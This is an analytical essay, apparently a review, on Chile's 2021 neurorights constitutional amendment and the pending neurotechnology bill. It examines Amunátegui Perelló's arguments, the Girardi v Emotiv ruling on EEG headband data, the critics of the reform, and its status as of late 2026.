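
The campaign began with Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, where Amunátegui has been a visiting professor. In 2017 Yuste's Morningside Group called for human rights rules on devices that connect to the brain. The Neurorights Foundation, which Yuste chairs, reports that he met Senator Guido Girardi in January 2019 to explore a constitutional amendment in Chile. On 7 October 2020 Girardi and four other senators submitted the amendment, along with an ordinary bill on neurotechnology.

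Neither the senators' motion nor the attendance list in the Senate committee's first report mentions Amunátegui. Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024) reproduces both documents. The list names more than thirty people who attended some of the committee's sessions, including Yuste, the lawyer Ciro Colombara and Paulina Ramos, who taught health ethics at UC. This does not contradict the biography, since people can advise senators without attending a hearing. But Amunátegui does not mention a role in his 2024 and 2025 articles either, so the claim rests mainly on the biography, and it is unclear which provisions he influenced.

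Congress changed the text considerably. The senators' version would have forbidden any authority or individual to use technology to increase, diminish or disturb a person's integrity without consent. The final version, now part of article 19 no. 1, requires scientific and technological development to serve people and to respect life and physical and mental integrity. It also requires the legislature to regulate the use of technology on people and to protect especially "brain activity" and information derived from it. It omits the direct ban and the reference to consent, so the amendment depends heavily on a later statute.

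### Brains and computers as signal processors

Amunátegui Perelló starts the 2025 article with the technology because he thinks a new legal institution needs social facts to justify it. He cites the American philosopher John Searle as his authority for this, and he cites no Roman sources in the article.

His comparison of brains and computers goes back to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts. A neuron either fires or stays silent, and all its pulses are equally strong. Pulses from other neurons push it towards firing or hold it back, and it fires only when their total reaches a threshold. McCulloch and Pitts showed that such cells can carry out logic. If a neuron receives pulses worth 1 from each of two others, a threshold of 2 makes it fire only when both are active, as in "and". A threshold of 1 lets it fire when either is active, as in "or". Amunátegui Perelló's own example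 is colour vision, in which a cell that needs signals from both red and blue receptors could represent purple.

Artificial neural networks derive from this simplified model, and the likeness leads him to the idea of connecting a brain to a computer with a device called a brain-computer interface.

An interface's distance from the neurons largely determines what it can read. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical waves through the skull. The signal is poor, but it can show how alert people are and whether something they see provokes a reaction. Companies already sell EEG headbands for meditation and for monitoring workers' attention, and primary schools in China have tried them on pupils. Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks oxygen in the blood. In a 2019 experiment, researchers used it to reconstruct pictures people were looking at, but the scanners are large and expensive.

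He overstates one result, reporting that Meta used magnetic recordings of the brain to reconstruct what people were hearing with more than 70% precision. Meta's model chose from a list of more than a thousand short speech segments, and the right one was among its ten best guesses more than 70% of the time. This is still impressive, but much easier than transcribing unknown speech.

Implants avoid the skull. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed, uses a Neuralink chip to play chess on a computer. Synchron, an Australian company, threads electrodes through the jugular vein to the brain. They let Rodney Gorham, who has a motor neuron disease and cannot otherwise communicate, write emails. Amunátegui Perelló warns that neither company had published its clinical results, so he relies on what they chose to show.

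### The three dangers

Amunátegui first discusses the danger that existing law may not protect neural data. These data are valuable because no two brains are alike, so a program has to learn from each person's recordings before it can interpret them. A company that keeps the recordings therefore has part of what it needs to interpret that person's brain activity again.

He also fears that companies could infer a person's sexual orientation, politics or religion from reactions to random images. That is plausible, but the experiments he describes recover what people see or hear, not what they believe. He himself says that EEG, the only one of these technologies sold in ordinary shops, gives very little information about what is happening in the brain.

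The third danger is manipulation. A company could exploit fears that a device has revealed, which requires no technology beyond the reading device. A device could also write emotions or ideas directly into the nervous system, but he gives no example of anyone writing an idea into a brain. His closest example is an electrode that treats Parkinson's disease by stimulating the thalamus, and he notes that it is not designed to communicate anything.

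### One principle and two rights

Amunátegui Perelló finds one principle and two rights in the new constitutional text. The principle is that all technology must serve human beings, and he leaves discussion of it for another occasion. The rights are mental privacy, which protects neural data, and cognitive liberty, which protects people from having their mental states manipulated through the nervous system.

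Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a longer list of four rights in 2017, adding mental integrity and psychological continuity, the sense of remaining the same person over time. Amunátegui Perelló thinks both largely overlap with cognitive liberty. A device that erased someone's memories without consent would violate all three. The American legal scholar Nita Farahany also merges them, and he points out that Chile had done so before her. His shorter list is more useful to a court, which would otherwise have to decide which of three overlapping rights a company had infringed.

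He distinguishes cognitive liberty from freedom of conscience, which the Chilean constitution protects separately. Freedom of conscience covers holding and professing beliefs, while cognitive liberty covers the brain activity underlying them. For example, a government that bans a religion violates freedom of conscience. An employer whose headset secretly makes workers calmer violates their cognitive liberty, even if their beliefs stay the same.

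This reading is reasonable, but it goes beyond the text, which mentions neither "cognitive liberty" nor "neurorights". He derives the right from the duty to protect brain activity. The constitution already guaranteed mental integrity, which would also cover the employer's headset, so mental privacy is the clearer addition.

### What the bill would do

In *Natural and Artificial Neural Networks*, Amunátegui Perelló (2022) presented the Chilean model to English-language readers, and in 2025 he still refers to that article for a full analysis of the bill. The bill allows neurotechnology to be developed freely but regulates its use. It distinguishes medical and research uses, which already have strict rules, from commercial products, which have few.

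Every neurotechnology for use on people would need registration with the Instituto de Salud Pública, the public health institute that registers medicines. The health authority could restrict or ban uses that

- influence a person's behaviour without consent
- exploit the weaknesses of specific groups
- extract data without authorisation or consent
- harm neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to form and prune connections, especially in children and adolescents.

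Amunátegui Perelló says the first three grounds are based on article 5 of the European Commission's draft AI Act. The grounds on behaviour and on vulnerable groups resemble that draft, but the ground on data differs from the corresponding point, which concerned social scoring by public authorities. The Commission published its draft in April 2021, six months after the senators submitted their bill, so any borrowing must have happened while the Senate was revising the bill.

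Under the bill, anyone who uses neurotechnology on another person would first need that person's free, informed and specific written consent, which the person could withdraw at any time. Outside medical treatment, the technology would also have to be reversible. He takes this to mean that people must be able to stop using it without detectable harm. The bill would also create crimes, such as secretly altering someone's behaviour to make them commit an offence.

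Article 9 makes the producer, the supplier and whoever administers the technology to a consumer strictly and jointly liable for harm. Suppose a headband from a shop in Santiago causes a seizure that costs 3 million pesos to treat. The buyer could claim the whole amount from the shop without proving that anyone was careless, and the shop could then try to recover it from a manufacturer abroad. There are exceptions, especially where the victim contributed to the harm, someone used the device in an unauthorised way, or the harm came solely from the administrator's malice.

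He defends strict liability by arguing that a consumer could hardly prove fault in such a complex technology. That is convincing, but the consumer would still have to prove that the headband caused the seizure, which may be just as hard.

Roman law had a similar rule. When something thrown from a lodging injured a passer-by, the victim could sue any of the occupants for the full amount, because no one could know who had thrown it (D.9.3.1.10–3). Bello kept the occupants liable in article 2328 of his code but divided the damages among them, so on this point the bill is closer to the Digest than to the code. Amunátegui Perelló does not draw the comparison, although it would have supported his case.

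He also does not return to his 2020 idea of a separate fund for algorithms. The bill makes companies directly liable, without a cap, and does not create a new kind of legal person. This is close to what critics of robot personality recommend. He thinks the bill could serve as a model for other countries.

### Girardi v Emotiv

A case under the amendment reached the Supreme Court before Congress had passed the bill. Emotiv, a company based in San Francisco, sells Insight, an EEG headband that records brain activity and stores it on the company's servers. Girardi, by then a former senator, bought one online and received it on 21 March 2023. He opened an account and uploaded his data. He said that when he wanted to close the account, Emotiv refused to delete the data because it was keeping them for "scientific and historical research".

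He brought an *acción de protección*, a fast procedure for defending constitutional rights that starts in a court of appeal. The senators had placed the amendment in article 19 no. 1 partly to make this procedure available. *En defensa de los neuroderechos* (Sánchez, Colombara and Monti, 2024) collects forty comments on the case, beginning with one by Amunátegui. Sánchez and Colombara lead the Kamanau Foundation, which helped bring the case to set a precedent. The collection therefore comes from the winning side, though it includes some critics.

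Emotiv replied that it complied with Chilean law and with the European Union's data protection regulation, which it called stricter. It also argued that users' data, once anonymised, became statistical information that it could use freely.

The court ruled unanimously against Emotiv on 9 August 2023. It relied on the amendment and on Law 20.120, a statute on research involving human beings that requires a person's prior, express, free and informed consent, which Emotiv had not obtained. The court held that information collected for one purpose cannot be used for another without the person's knowledge and approval. It ordered Emotiv to delete everything it held on Girardi, and told the health and customs authorities to examine whether the device could lawfully enter the country.

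Amunátegui calls the judgment well reasoned and precise, and expects many later cases on mental privacy to build on it. In the 2025 article he adds that the court treated neural data as sensitive whether a doctor or a company had collected them. He also thinks the case showed that Chile's existing data protection law was insufficient, and that even the European regulation would be insufficient.

The judgment supports the first of these conclusions only in part. The court relied mainly on the lack of consent to research, a requirement set by an ordinary statute in force since 2006. The case did not test the European regulation, although Emotiv asserted that it complied. The defence of anonymity was also weaker than it sounded, because a company can delete one person's data on request only if it can still tell which data belong to that person.

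The order to the authorities achieved less than the order to delete the data. According to Stanford Law School's *Even Chile’s Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone*, the public health institute concluded in 2024 that Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv marketed it for research and personal use, not for diagnosis or treatment. The device therefore fell outside the institute's ordinary control. The bill would close this gap by requiring registration whatever the device is for. In his foreword to the collection by Sánchez and colleagues, Yuste adds that the bill would protect the data as medical data.

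Insight also turns brain signals into performance scores and detects facial expressions. Stanford Law School points out that the judgment dealt much less clearly with such inferences than with stored recordings. This matters for Amunátegui's concerns because an employer may be far more interested in a concentration score than in the brain signals behind it.

### Are neurorights vague or unnecessary?

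Several Chilean scholars have criticised the amendment as vague. Amunátegui Perelló answers that constitutions are normally worded this way and that the amendment requires the legislature to supply the detail. He adds that the Senate has already approved a bill that does so. Luis Villavicencio Miranda and Alejandra Zúñiga Fajuri, two of the critics he cites, have since extended their criticism to the ruling. *Neuroderechos en Chile*, which they wrote with Belisario, assesses the reform, the bill and the ruling together.

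His answer is fair as a point about constitutions, and the Supreme Court was able to apply the text. But the answer works only if the statute is precise and Congress passes it. *Protegiendo la mente* objects that the bill also leaves the concept of "the mental" too vague, which could make it hard to build detailed rules on it. His answer doesn't meet this objection, because it refers critics of the constitution to the bill.

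The text's breadth is already having effects outside neurotechnology. In July 2026 a committee of the Chamber of Deputies approved in principle three bills on children's safety online. According to CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?*, the proposals invoke the constitutional duty to protect brain activity. Social media affect the brain, but so do schools, coffee and television, so somebody will have to decide what the duty covers.

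Other critics consider neurorights redundant. Eduardo Bertoni, a human rights lawyer who contributed to the collection on the Emotiv case, argues that people need to know and apply the rights they already have, and that the judgment relied on existing international instruments. *A Situated Approach to Neurorights Legislation in Chile* argues that each country must examine its own law first, and finds that Chilean law already protects people well enough in most relevant cases.

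Amunátegui Perelló has no full answer to this. To protect privacy, a legislator could simply add neural data to the list of sensitive data, as Colorado did in 2024. He calls that law partial because it leaves out cognitive liberty, but critics can reply that mental integrity already covers manipulation. His best argument is a practical one, that existing law did not require any authority to check Insight before it went on sale and generally required a buyer harmed by it to prove fault. The bill would change both through registration and strict liability, but Congress could have passed such a bill without amending the constitution.

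### The position in late 2026

The bill has not yet become law, so registration, written consent for headbands and strict liability remain proposals. It passed the Senate unanimously and went to the Chamber of Deputies, whose committee on science and the future was hearing experts in April 2026 and planned to hear Yuste. *AI and Neurotechnology Regulation in Chile* contrasts the bill's slow progress with the amendment's quick approval, and notes that both now face criticism despite their early support.

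Chile's new data protection law is not in force either. Amunátegui Perelló correctly described it as still before Congress when he submitted his article in June 2024, but it became law that December, before the article appeared. It was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. El Mostrador reported on 19 November that Congress had voted to delay it until October 2027 (*Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales*, 2026). Congress also voted to appoint the new data protection agency's council early, so that the agency could set its criteria before the law takes effect.

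The new law's definition of sensitive data includes health data, biometric data and a person's biological profile, but does not name neural data. A recording made to diagnose epilepsy would clearly count as health data. The agency or a court would have to decide whether data from a headband that measures concentration falls under the definition. Until then, someone in Girardi's position has to rely on the 1999 data protection law, the constitution and the Emotiv judgment.
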